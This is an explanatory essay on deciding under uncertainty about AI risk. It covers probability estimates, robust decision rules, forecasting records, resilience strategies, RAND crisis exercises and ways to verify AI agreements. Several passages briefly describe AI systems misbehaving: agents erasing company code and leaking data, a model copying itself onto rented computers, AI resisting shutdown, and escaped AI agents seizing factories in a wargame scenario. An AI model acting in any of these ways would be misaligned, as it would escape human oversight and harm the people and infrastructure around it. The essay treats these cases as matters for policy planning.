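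Putting probabilities in numbers makes a disagreement clear but doesn't settle it. In 2011 President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95%, the agency's deputy director about 60%, and teams assigned to be sceptical as little as 30 or 40%. Obama complained that the figures disguised the uncertainty, and he treated the odds as fifty-fifty. According to a review of Friedman's *War and Chance* in the CIA's journal, by an officer writing as Charles Heard (2019), Friedman thinks Obama should have concluded about two in three.

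Friedman divides opponents of numerical probabilities into three groups. Agnostics think judgements about world politics are too unreliable to be useful. He answers that if nobody could say anything about a policy's likely results, nobody could call one policy better than another. He also cites nearly a million forecasts, collected with funding from American intelligence agencies, which show that people can estimate probabilities in world politics with some precision. Rejectionists fear that numbers will make arbitrary opinions look rigorous and expose analysts to unfair blame. Cynics point out that leaders and analysts often have selfish reasons to stay vague.

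Experiments give the rejectionists some support. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, reports experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical estimates became less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather information first. But when the professionals made the estimates themselves, using numbers increased their overconfidence, especially among the weaker forecasters. Leaders therefore have more reason to ask others for numerical estimates than to rely on their own.

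Heard accepts much of Friedman's argument but thinks it leaves out politics. Advisers usually compare options within a policy that nobody intends to reconsider, so they ask which option is more likely to work, not whether any of them will. A better estimate can inform the debate over those options but rarely settles it.

### An option nobody wants

Robust rules are meant to avoid arguments about probability, but with some of them, adding a new plan can change which of the existing plans is selected. In the earlier regret example, a reckless plan changed which of the others had the smallest maximum regret, and so which one Savage's minimax regret rule selected. The same thing can happen with only two futures. Suppose a ministry can afford either cyber defences for hospitals or a vaccine stockpile, and the futures it plans for are a wave of cyberattacks and a pandemic. Then somebody proposes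 closing the borders permanently. The payoffs in this example are invented.

| Option | Payoff in cyberattacks | Payoff in a pandemic | Greatest regret, first two options | Greatest regret, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defences | 10 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Vaccine stockpile | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Closed borders | −20 | 12 | – | 30 |

With two options, the rule selects cyber defences. Adding a third option, closing the borders, raises the best possible result in a pandemic from 8 to 12. The rule then selects vaccines, although the ministry has learned nothing new about vaccines, cyberattacks or pandemics.

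The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. He thought a reasonable rule should satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that adding an option that isn't chosen cannot change the choice among the others. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that if an existing option does best in even one future, an official can get the minimax regret rule to select it by adding a suitable new option. The new option must also do best in some future, because otherwise it would not change the regret of the existing options.

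Someone who used probabilities would not have this problem. Cyber defences do better on average than vaccines if the chance of the pandemic future is below about 56%, and vaccines do better if it is higher. Adding border closure as an option doesn't change that threshold.

The economist Charles Manski defends the rule in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019). He points out that Chernoff offered little argument beyond his feeling that a reasonable rule would not behave this way. Also, if a plan's greatest regret is small, its result is close to the best available in every future considered. The defence works best when nobody can tamper with the list of options, but in a ministry, the officials who write the list often care which option is chosen.

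### Which worst case?

Another rule selects the plan with the best worst result, regardless of regret. The statistician Abraham Wald studied it, and Savage called it "ultrapessimistic". In the table, the worst payoff is 4 for cyber defences and 5 for vaccines, so the rule selects vaccines, whether or not border closure is on the list.

The rule's weakness is instead that adding a future to the list can change its choice. Suppose an engineer points out that a long power cut would spoil the refrigerated vaccines, and that in this future the stockpile would score −5 and cyber defences 2. The rule now selects cyber defences. An opponent could answer with a future in which the cyber defences fail even more badly. The only way to end this exchange is to decide that some futures are too unlikely to list, which is a judgement of probability that sorts futures only into likely enough or not.

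Lempert and colleagues advise planners to include doubtful futures. This is sensible when looking for a plan's weaknesses, but under Wald's rule a single far-fetched future could determine which plan is chosen. The rule is also hard to apply when every option risks its own disaster. In *Terrible Ifs*, an essay on security policy, Benjamin Friedman argues that the precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids both action and inaction because both are dangerous. With AI, someone who plans only for the worst case could end up racing for fear of a rival's domination, or stopping for fear of losing control of AI.

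### Unknown odds

The best-known argument against relying on single probabilities comes from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, a 1961 paper by the RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg. He described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws one ball, and people can bet on its colour, with the same prize for any winning bet.

Most people would rather bet on red than on black. But when offered "red or yellow" or "black or yellow", most prefer "black or yellow". The first choice makes sense if there are fewer than 30 black balls, and the second if there are more than 30, so no single estimate justifies both. Still, people choose this way because they know that red wins one time in three and "black or yellow" two times in three, while the odds of the other two bets are unknown.

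Ellsberg's evidence was informal, but later experiments have repeatedly found the same pattern. He also reported that some thoughtful people, including Savage, kept to their choices after he showed them that those choices violated Savage's own theory of rational choice. Avoiding unknown odds seems even more reasonable if an opponent may have filled the urn. A government guessing about a rival's secret laboratory is in roughly that position.

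In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this caution into a rule. A planner who can't settle on one probability uses a range, works out each option's average payoff at every probability in the range, and chooses the option whose lowest average is highest. With Ellsberg's urn, the rule leads to the bets that most people pick. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) notes that adding or removing options never changes how the rule ranks the others, so it avoids Chernoff's objection.

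The rule's choice still depends on where the range ends. Suppose the ministry puts the chance of a pandemic between 20% and 60%. The lowest average is 6.4 for cyber defences and 5.6 for vaccines, so the rule selects cyber defences. If an adviser persuades the ministry to raise the upper limit to 80%, the lowest average for cyber defences drops to 5.2, so the rule selects vaccines. If the range covered everything from 0 to 100%, the rule would be the same as Wald's.

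John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, reject even probability ranges for many important decisions. In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), they argue that probabilities mean little when nobody can list the possible outcomes. They say leaders should first ask what is going on, develop an account of it that others can challenge, and choose a course that will hold up even if the account is wrong. They read Obama's "fifty-fifty" as an honest admission that he did not know whether bin Laden was there, while Friedman sees it as a failure to combine the evidence.

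Kay and King are right that a number can hide a poor understanding of the situation, but Obama still had to decide whether to order the raid. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and managers had to use rough, disputed judgements because postponing the launch was also a decision.

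### Estimates of extinction

The dispute became very public in September 2026, when Anthropic's head of alignment science gave a 10% chance that AI would destroy humanity. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026), in *We’re all going to die? What does IR theory say?*, described the reaction as a bidding war, with people citing estimates of 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 20% from Elon Musk, and 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Like Knight, Gunitsky separates risk from uncertainty, and he argues that people who give such figures are trying to treat uncertainty as risk when they have no past cases to work from. He therefore thinks the percentages seem more precise than they are, though the danger may be real.

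The wider range of estimates supports him. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists figures from 0% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, and puts Hinton at about 50%, well above the figure Gunitsky quotes. Some of the spread may come from how people interpret the question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control, and that there is no standard method for estimating any of them. The experts also divide into those who see AI as a tool people can control and those who see it as an agent they can't, so an average of the two groups' estimates would reflect almost nobody's view.

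*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s why* describes how its author estimated the risk. He assigned probabilities to 11 claims and calculated a risk of about 37.5%. That seemed far too high to him, so he adjusted for possible biases and got 3.38%. A year later his estimate was 17.42%. The decimals are meaningless when the estimate can grow fivefold in a year. Long chains of claims are also very sensitive to small changes. If disaster required 11 independent steps, lowering the probability of each from 90% to 80% would cut the overall risk from 31% to 9%. But readers can at least see which claims they dispute, which they couldn't do if he had written only that the risk was "serious".

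Gunitsky accepts percentages as long as everyone understands that they express personal confidence. Jeffrey Friedman similarly separates a probability from the confidence behind it. A person might give a 50% chance to heads on a coin toss and to a candidate in an unfamiliar election, but trust only the first figure. Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser judge confidence by how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable people disagree, and how much new information could change the estimate. Extinction estimates do badly on all three criteria, and a leader should be told that along with the number.

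Even a poor estimate of a risk can be useful if the possible values are far enough apart. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who studies the risk of nuclear war, argues that estimates accurate only to within a factor of ten or a hundred can still help. If deterrence had a one in 100 million chance of failing each year, there would be little reason to change it. At 1% a year, it would have a 63% chance of failing within a century.

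However high the stakes, leaders still need some estimate of the probability. If any chance of a large enough disaster justified action, anyone could block anything by inventing a terrible threat. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that people who warn about AI say the probability of disaster is far from tiny. That is true of Hinton and Amodei, but the answer won't persuade anyone who agrees with LeCun, because it relies on the estimates they dispute.

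### How well anyone forecasts world events

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics and checking which came true. The experts did barely better than chance. He later found a small group, whom he called superforecasters, who did much better. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) explains how ForecastBench, a project of an institute that Tetlock leads, now compares superforecasters with AI. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and one who is always certain and always right scores 100. Superforecasters typically score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, and ordinary people 62.8. Even the best scores are closer to that of someone who always says 50% than to a perfect score. The comparison between superforecasters and AI is imperfect because the superforecasters answered their questions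 in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones.

The forecasting platform Metaculus gives professional forecasters and AI systems the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system. In late August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, which was still under way. De Neufville, who reported those standings and works with a company that makes AI forecasters, considers such tournaments closer to exhibitions than to strict tests.

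Most of these questions have answers within months, so forecasters soon learn from their mistakes, and they can often look up how similar events turned out. They can't do either for a one-off event years away, and small surprises have more time to add up. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that the accuracy of the experts in Tetlock's earlier research declined towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead.

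It is also hard to tell who is good at forecasting rare events. Suppose one person gives a type of event a 10% chance and another gives it 20%. In ten cases, the first expects it to happen once and the second expects it twice, a difference that luck could easily produce. Telling the two forecasters apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly 70 cases. The extinction estimates in Gunitsky's list differ by about this much, and nobody will ever have 70 cases to check them against. A strong record on elections and ceasefires shows that a forecaster reasons carefully, but it can't show whether 10% or 20% is the better estimate of extinction risk.

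### Where the decision flips

Leaders can often decide without knowing which figure is right. They can work out the probability at which their decision would change, such as the 10% threshold for the hedge in the earlier regret example, and argue only about whether the true figure is above or below it. If Obama thought the raid was worth the risk at 50%, he didn't need his advisers to agree on whether the figure was 60% or 95%.

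Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and an AI disaster would cost 1,000. If the safeguard removed a tenth of the risk, it would be worth buying whenever the chance of disaster was above 1%. Everyone in Gunitsky's list would buy it despite their different estimates, but LeCun would still refuse. If it removed only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold would rise to 10%, and people with estimates near that figure could disagree about whether to buy it. If it removed only a thousandth, nobody should buy it, however high their estimate.

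The threshold also depends on how bad people think the disaster would be, a judgment no forecaster can make for them. And a real policy involves several uncertain quantities, so many combinations of their values may change the decision. Leaders need to know the reasons for an estimate and what would change it, and de Neufville thinks a lone probability tells them too little about either. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that people who decide whether to deploy an AI system should show that they can explain and challenge the case for its safety, and record what they don't understand. The researchers have designed tests for this but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

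In the example, how well the safeguard works matters more than whether the chance of disaster is 10% or 25%. It is also easier to study, because researchers can check within months whether a monitoring system catches AI agents that break their rules. Forecasters who predict the results will then learn how accurate they were.

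## Planning for the worst case and building resilience

Some planners think leaders should stop asking which future is coming and make sure the state could cope with the bad ones.

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that the US government should be able to change its strategy quickly, whether its members are bullish or bearish about AI. They think AI could force leaders to change their priorities this decade, as other events did to recent presidents. George W. Bush planned to reduce the country's commitments abroad until the September 11 attacks. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when the Arab revolutions drew him back. Joe Biden wanted calm relations with Russia so he could concentrate on China, and then Russia invaded Ukraine. Officials could foresee many of the forces behind these events but mostly had no plans for the most difficult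 forms they might take.

Their advice is milder than their title suggests. Someone who literally assumed the worst would have the same trouble as a planner using Wald's rule, because an opponent can always add a worse future to the list. Preparing to respond avoids some of this trouble, since one measure can cover many causes. A hospital with its own generator and paper records can keep working after a storm, a foreign cyberattack or an attack by AI agents that nobody controls. But to decide how many generators to buy, the government still needs some idea of how often the power will fail.

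### Riding out the transition

In nuclear planning, a country with a second-strike capability can ride out an attack and still retaliate, so it has less reason to fire first in a crisis. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies this idea to AI. Karl Mueller also advised the leading country not to oversell AGI.

The United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous critique on a blog, lists some of the measures: hardened and dispersed facilities, spare capacity, protection for key people, a new agency to speed up the response, and an intelligence centre to watch rivals' AI.

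The faster a country counters new weapons, the less time it spends exposed to them. If a rival fielded a new kind of AI-designed weapon every 18 months and the United States took 12 months to counter each one, the United States would be exposed two-thirds of the time. Cutting its response to six months would reduce that to one-third. But if the rival fielded a new weapon every six months and the response still took 12, the United States would always be exposed to at least one.

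Frelinger and Mueller do not recommend trying to win the race to AGI. They think an all-out race is dangerous because states enter it expecting the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Racing is also risky because, according to the blog's summary, it succeeds only if the United States reaches AGI first, the benefits come quickly, no rival attacks before then, the advantage lasts, and society copes with the disruption. If each condition had an independent 80% chance, the chance of all five holding would be only about 33%.

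Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid disrupting American technological progress and to leave later leaders as many options as possible, so they don't try to slow AI down either. The United States could harden its data centres without an agreement with China.

According to the blog's critique, the strategy may need more resources than Frelinger and Mueller suggest, since spare capacity and dispersed sites take money and engineers away from improving AI. The critique also points out that Frelinger and Mueller doubt states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet rely on spotting dangerous uses of AI early enough to counter them. Some dangerous uses are easier to spot than progress toward AGI, since a drone swarm needs factories and test flights that outsiders can see. But a new cyberattack tool may be as well hidden as progress inside a laboratory, so the strategy is weakest against such tools.

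If the United States hardens its data centres, Beijing might also see that as preparation for a confrontation. This is another example of the security dilemma, although a spare data centre threatens China less than a missile does.

### If one rival pulls away for good

Rideout looks least useful if one country's lead keeps growing. The blog's critique is that if AI can improve itself, riding out the transition "may merely postpone strategic irrelevance". This objection depends on whether early leads last, and RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) sets out two views. One is that early leads erode because rivals can invest and imitate, while the other is that AGI may let the leader entrench its position and permanently limit its rivals' ability to compete.

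A country's lead in AI can hold steady or grow. Suppose two countries each double their AI capability every year, and one is a year behind. The follower will always have half the leader's capability. Now suppose the leader's AI speeds up its research so much that the follower takes two years to double its capability while the leader takes one. After six years, the follower will have only a sixteenth of the leader's capability. In both cases, spare data centres would protect the follower from attack but would not close the gap.

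The harm to the follower would depend on what that gap allowed the leader to do. If nuclear retaliation still deters conquest, as Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, a resilient nuclear power could keep its independence while losing markets, allies and influence. A country without nuclear weapons would have less protection.

The objection also matters less to the country in the lead. If the United States gained a permanent lead, resilience would help make the transition safer, because China would have less to gain from a desperate attack on facilities that could survive it. If China gained the lead, Rideout would give the United States time but no way to catch up. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy therefore addresses the danger of preventive war well, but the danger of domination only partly.

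### Accidents as a running cost

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Brian Jackson (2026), also of RAND, gives another reason to doubt that the first country to reach AGI will stay ahead. He expects "normal AI accidents" as companies put AI agents into complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some accidents are inevitable in such systems because nobody can foresee every way small failures will combine. Agents have already erased companies' code and leaked sensitive information. In a survey of companies that use AI, only one in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

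Jackson describes four futures that fall between abundance and catastrophe. In all four, AI brings large benefits, but the harm from accidents, misuse and unrest ranges from small to far greater than the benefits. A country that reaches advanced AI first starts receiving the benefits and suffering the harm before others do. In the long run, the difference between the benefits and the harm matters most.

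He illustrates this with a runner-up that gets the technology later but has 5% lower costs. The table shows the idea with invented numbers. Each country gains 100 a year before costs, and the runner-up starts five years late.

| Winner's yearly cost | Winner's yearly net gain | Runner-up's yearly net gain | When the runner-up's total is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 81 | After 405 years |
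| 80 | 20 | 24 | After 30 years |
| 95 | 5 | 9.75 | After about 10 years |
| 104 | −4 | 1.2 | From the start |

A small advantage in managing accidents can therefore decide the contest only if accidents consume most of what AI produces. Jackson describes the costs of accidents so far as relatively modest, and says they have fallen largely on the people and organisations that caused them. This is closer to the case in the top row, where a 5% saving is worth almost nothing against a five-year head start.

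The example also assumes that the runner-up eventually gets the same technology and benefits. If the winner could keep its AI to itself, or if its benefits grew each year, the runner-up might never catch up. Jackson thinks a monopoly would probably break down, and that the winner would have large development debts to repay in the meantime. He may be right, but this is the same dispute about whether a lead can last.

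In the worst futures accidents also spread across borders, so a country that used little AI would still pay for other people's mistakes. This gives every country a reason to limit the damage, including those with no hope of leading. Jackson's proposals are mostly ordinary precautions:

- People who let an AI agent manage their money could keep a separate account that it cannot reach.
- A company could cap the number of orders an agent may place in an hour, so that a mistake does not turn into thousands of purchases.
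- Power and water companies could keep the ability to run their systems by hand.
- A data centre could develop the means to shut off one customer's AI without disconnecting everyone else's.

The last two cost money every year and help only when something goes wrong. After the September 11 attacks, researchers worried that companies would not invest in protection if a careless neighbour could still ruin them. The same problem could discourage spending on AI resilience unless governments or insurers require it. Jackson finds that the American and Chinese AI strategies both mention managing risk, but neither treats it as a way to gain an advantage.

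### What a government must be able to do

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried out a way for governments to decide without forecasts which precautions to pay for first. They argue that it is easier to say what a crisis would require than how likely it is. For example, officials who disagree completely about the odds of an unreleased AI model copying itself onto rented computers can still work out who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal power it would need to have the computers switched off.

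They borrowed principles from Robust Decision Making but tested government capabilities instead of whole policies. They began with four classes of threat. For each class, they chose three yes-or-no questions and looked for a scenario to fit every combination of answers.

| Threat | Questions that define the scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Do only a few actors have the capability? Is the harm tangible? Has AI been improving itself? |
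| Concentration of power | Does anyone intend the outcome? Does the actor have authority to use the AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does anyone intend the outcome? Does the actor have authority? Do only a few actors have the capability? |
| AI and cyberattack | Does anyone intend the outcome? Do only a few actors have the capability? Does the AI act without human approval? |

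Three questions give eight combinations, so a full set would have 32 scenarios. The paper gives the size of the actual library as both 28 and 29. Covering the combinations stops planners from filling the list with whatever worries them most. Of 15 national scenarios that American emergency planners once used, 12 were about terrorism. The choice of questions still shapes the result, but readers can see and dispute that choice.

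The researchers then defined 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing an AI system's deployment. They screened each capability by asking whether the scenario creates a need for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. A government can combine these ratings in different ways, depending on its priorities.

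| Decision rule | A capability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | It helps at least partly, and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly, and nothing can replace it |
| Worst-case | It is load-bearing, and the scenario threatens human existence |

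The no-regret rule here is looser than the usual meaning of the term, since a capability does not have to help in every scenario.

Under most of the rules, coordination capabilities ranked highest, chiefly mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries. Mengesha and colleagues therefore suggest that a government might start building these before its members agree on how much risk to accept. At little cost, it could name a lead agency for each kind of crisis and check which laboratories, suppliers and allied regulators would take part in a response.

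The results were very different under the decisive-only rule. Coordination helps in many crises but seldom ends them, and mobilising institutions met the rule in only 4% of scenarios. Containing an AI system's deployment met it in 32%, the highest share.

Some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. A government with an independent 90% chance of making each one work would have only a 28% chance of making all 12 work, so partial preparation might achieve very little. Loss of control was also the hardest kind of crisis to improvise for. In 62% of the pairings of a capability with a loss-of-control scenario, the government would need the capability but could not put it together in time, compared with 36% for cyberattack scenarios.

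These numbers are very weak evidence. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves after building the scenarios. The 52 unrated capabilities could change the ranking completely. In a library of about 28 scenarios, 4% is a single scenario, so the figure would double if one rater changed their mind about one more scenario. The agreement between rules is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the rules reuse the same ratings, and mobilising institutions would help at least a little in almost any emergency. Mengesha and colleagues say they consider the ranking tentative and offer the pilot as a demonstration of the method.

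As with any unweighted list of futures, how much each kind of crisis counts depends on how many scenarios of that kind are in the library. The method identifies what a government should be able to do, but not when to pay for it.

In one scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", no capability was indispensable. Mengesha and colleagues think their list may have a gap, or the problem may be one that an emergency response can't solve. The second explanation fits the objection to Rideout, since one country's permanent lead would not be a crisis with an end.

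### Rehearsing the day after

RAND has also asked officials and analysts to act out AI crises and say what they needed. Its "Day After AGI" exercises last two hours and require no preparation. In describing the series for RAND, Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts its total in the hundreds. RAND publishes the results for each scenario in a separate report under the title *Infinite Potential*.

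*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The players acted as the president's senior national security advisers. They learned that a huge cyberattack of unknown origin had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they heard that AI agents were responsible. The agents were spreading around the world and taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

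The four groups had 50 players in all. Seven were current or former senior principals in the US government, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts. Only one group consisted entirely of people with government experience.

The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they thought AI agents had escaped human control, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. They could not prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess could have driven away the partner they needed most.

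They did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating suspect data centres, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they lacked much of what they wanted to use:

- a way to analyse an AI system quickly and trace an attack to its source
- the ability to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything
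- communications that the AI agents could not have compromised
- backups for finance, food and health care
- a private channel to Beijing for discussing an AI that had escaped control

In every run the players wanted to strike back at the agents, but they did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought that by the second turn an effective response might be nearly impossible, which is an argument for preparing earlier. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

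Two Moonshots, a game that RAND ran six times, began with a report that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then said it had already reached what it considered AGI and asked the government for support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential* that players often favoured more investment and looser energy rules. Some suggested giving AI companies access to classified data.

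The players' larger recommendations depended on whether they expected the first country with AGI to gain an advantage, and how long they thought it would last. Players who expected such an advantage wanted aggressive action, fast enough to bypass normal government procedures. Those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were more willing to give up some advantage over China in return for an understanding with it. The players wanted to check the companies' technical claims and judge quickly whether a lead would last, but the government had no way to do either.

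Leaders probably still need to ask which future will come. The players could agree on backups and secure communications without a forecast, but they needed one to choose between confronting China and cooperating with it.

The exercises are better evidence of what officials find confusing than of what would work. No run of Robot Insurgency tested whether the tools players asked for would have helped, though RAND plans to give some of them to future players to see what difference they make. The requests also depend on the scenario. Players facing escaped AI agents naturally ask for weapons against them. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 people about a pandemic from an AI-generated virus, and there the top request was better biological surveillance and early warning. If a government bought whatever each exercise recommended, its priorities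 would depend on which scenarios the designers had chosen.

Some needs recur across scenarios and countries. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each session with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. Like the American players, the Europeans had no independent way to assess the AI and had to rely on its developer's account of the risks. They also had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one.

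Governments could fix some of this at little cost before a crisis. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends regular joint exercises for officials and AI companies, a formal review after each incident, and talks with other countries, including adversaries, about how to respond to AI incidents as they happen.

Other problems would remain. In the European story, the government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. Any influence officials had over FlowGPT's developer no longer helped, because criminals could switch to the other model.

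## Reducing the danger at its source

Backups such as a hospital's spare generator help in a power cut whatever caused it, but they may not be enough for some of the dangers people fear from AI. An engineered pathogen that spreads before anyone has a vaccine, or an AI system that resists every attempt to shut it down, might leave little to recover with. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second turn. If they were right, governments have to slow or limit the work that creates such dangers, or deter others from doing it.

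### Why survival depends on rivals

Many political scientists assume that each state must secure its own survival by arming itself and finding allies. Nathan Sears argued in *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* (2021) that this approach no longer works against dangers that could destroy humanity. A country with the world's strongest army could still perish in a nuclear war or pandemic that other people started, so its survival depends partly on other states' restraint. Similarly, a country gains little from its own caution with AI if a careless country loses control of its AI.

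States may understand this and still not act on it. Sears, in his doctoral dissertation *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), studied cases in which people warned the great powers of a danger to all humanity. He found that the powers often failed to treat it as a shared threat. Rivalry led them to see it as a matter of national security, and so to ask what their rival would gain from any remedy.

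The Baruch Plan is an example. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new UN commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from mining uranium to running reactors. Its inspectors would have had wide access, and no state could have used its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would have given up its bombs, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the weapons first and settle the controls later. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan got no further.

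Each side proposed an order of steps that would have left the other exposed. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own bomb programme while the United States still had a monopoly. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm without knowing what Soviet scientists were building. Better drafting probably would not have saved the plan, since Stalin had already ordered a crash programme and the Americans tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks.

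A limit on AI would raise a similar problem. China might reject a freeze today because it would preserve the American lead, and Washington might not accept a limit that let China catch up first. The table compares four proposals for dealing with this rivalry.

| Proposal | How it would work | What states must observe | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt or cap | Nobody develops AI beyond an agreed limit | Where AI chips are and what they are doing | Hidden chips, or new methods that need fewer of them |
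| Restraint and reassurance | Rivals promise not to attack each other's AI work, and stay roughly level | How far the other side has got | One side suddenly pulls far ahead |
| Cartel | Leading states and firms make military AI recognisable | Whether weapons carry the agreed marks | Unmarked weapons, or dangers from civilian AI |
| Threat of sabotage | Rivals wreck any bid for sole control of superintelligence | When a project becomes such a bid | False alarms, late attacks or a wider war |

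### Checking a halt

Campaigners differ on which AI development should stop. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to superintelligence. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), he calls for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that improves itself. He also wants every country to shut out AI companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. That would give smaller countries some leverage without a treaty, but it would do little to stop an army, or a company that doesn't need customers in those countries.

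A state that stopped would want proof that its rivals had stopped too. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how countries such as the United States and China could check on each other. Their main example is a cap on the computing power used to train a model. They admit that computing power is only a rough proxy for danger, but inspectors can measure it, whereas nobody yet has a reliable test of whether an advanced system is safe.

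Checking would start with advanced AI chips. Inspectors could track them from the few factories that can make them, which Scher and Thiergart think is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could immediately visit known data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Later, servers around the world could check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply, since a distant chip cannot answer as fast as a nearby one. The weak point is the secret key that identifies the chip, because anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location.

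Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. A data centre could keep a log of its work, and inspectors could rerun samples at a site that both governments trusted. They would then check whether the unexplained chip time was enough for a banned training run. If such a run takes 10 million chip-hours, a site with 10,000 chips that can account for 95% of its chip time over a year would have about 4.4 million unexplained chip-hours, which is too few. But three such sites working together would have 13 million. Developers are getting better at spreading training over several sites, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small ones.

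Slow connections between groups of chips would make this kind of cheating harder. Chips must exchange far more data to train a model than to answer users' questions. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and slow external ones could therefore serve users efficiently but contribute little to a large training run. Inspectors could check these connections without seeing any of the company's code.

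Engineers could also attach a tamper-resistant processor to each chip to record or restrict what it does. Neither government would trust a device that only the other had designed. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each side supply its own processor and that the chip lock if the two processors disagree. Or each side could build the protective casing for the other's chips.

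They would also have inspectors examine one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If a cheat slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. With 5,000 the chance would be above 99%, but with 50 it would be only 5%. Random checks would therefore probably catch someone who needed thousands of chips to train a large model, but would probably miss someone who wanted to steal a trained model, which Aarne and Petrie think might take only one compromised device.

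A cap also weakens as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, after two years a training run at the limit would achieve what had once taken nine times as much computing power. Scher and Thiergart add that agreements may eventually have to cover later stages of training and the everyday use of models. A ban on self-improving AI would be even harder to check, because the evidence is in a company's research, not in the number of its chips. Even METR's estimates from inside Anthropic varied widely.

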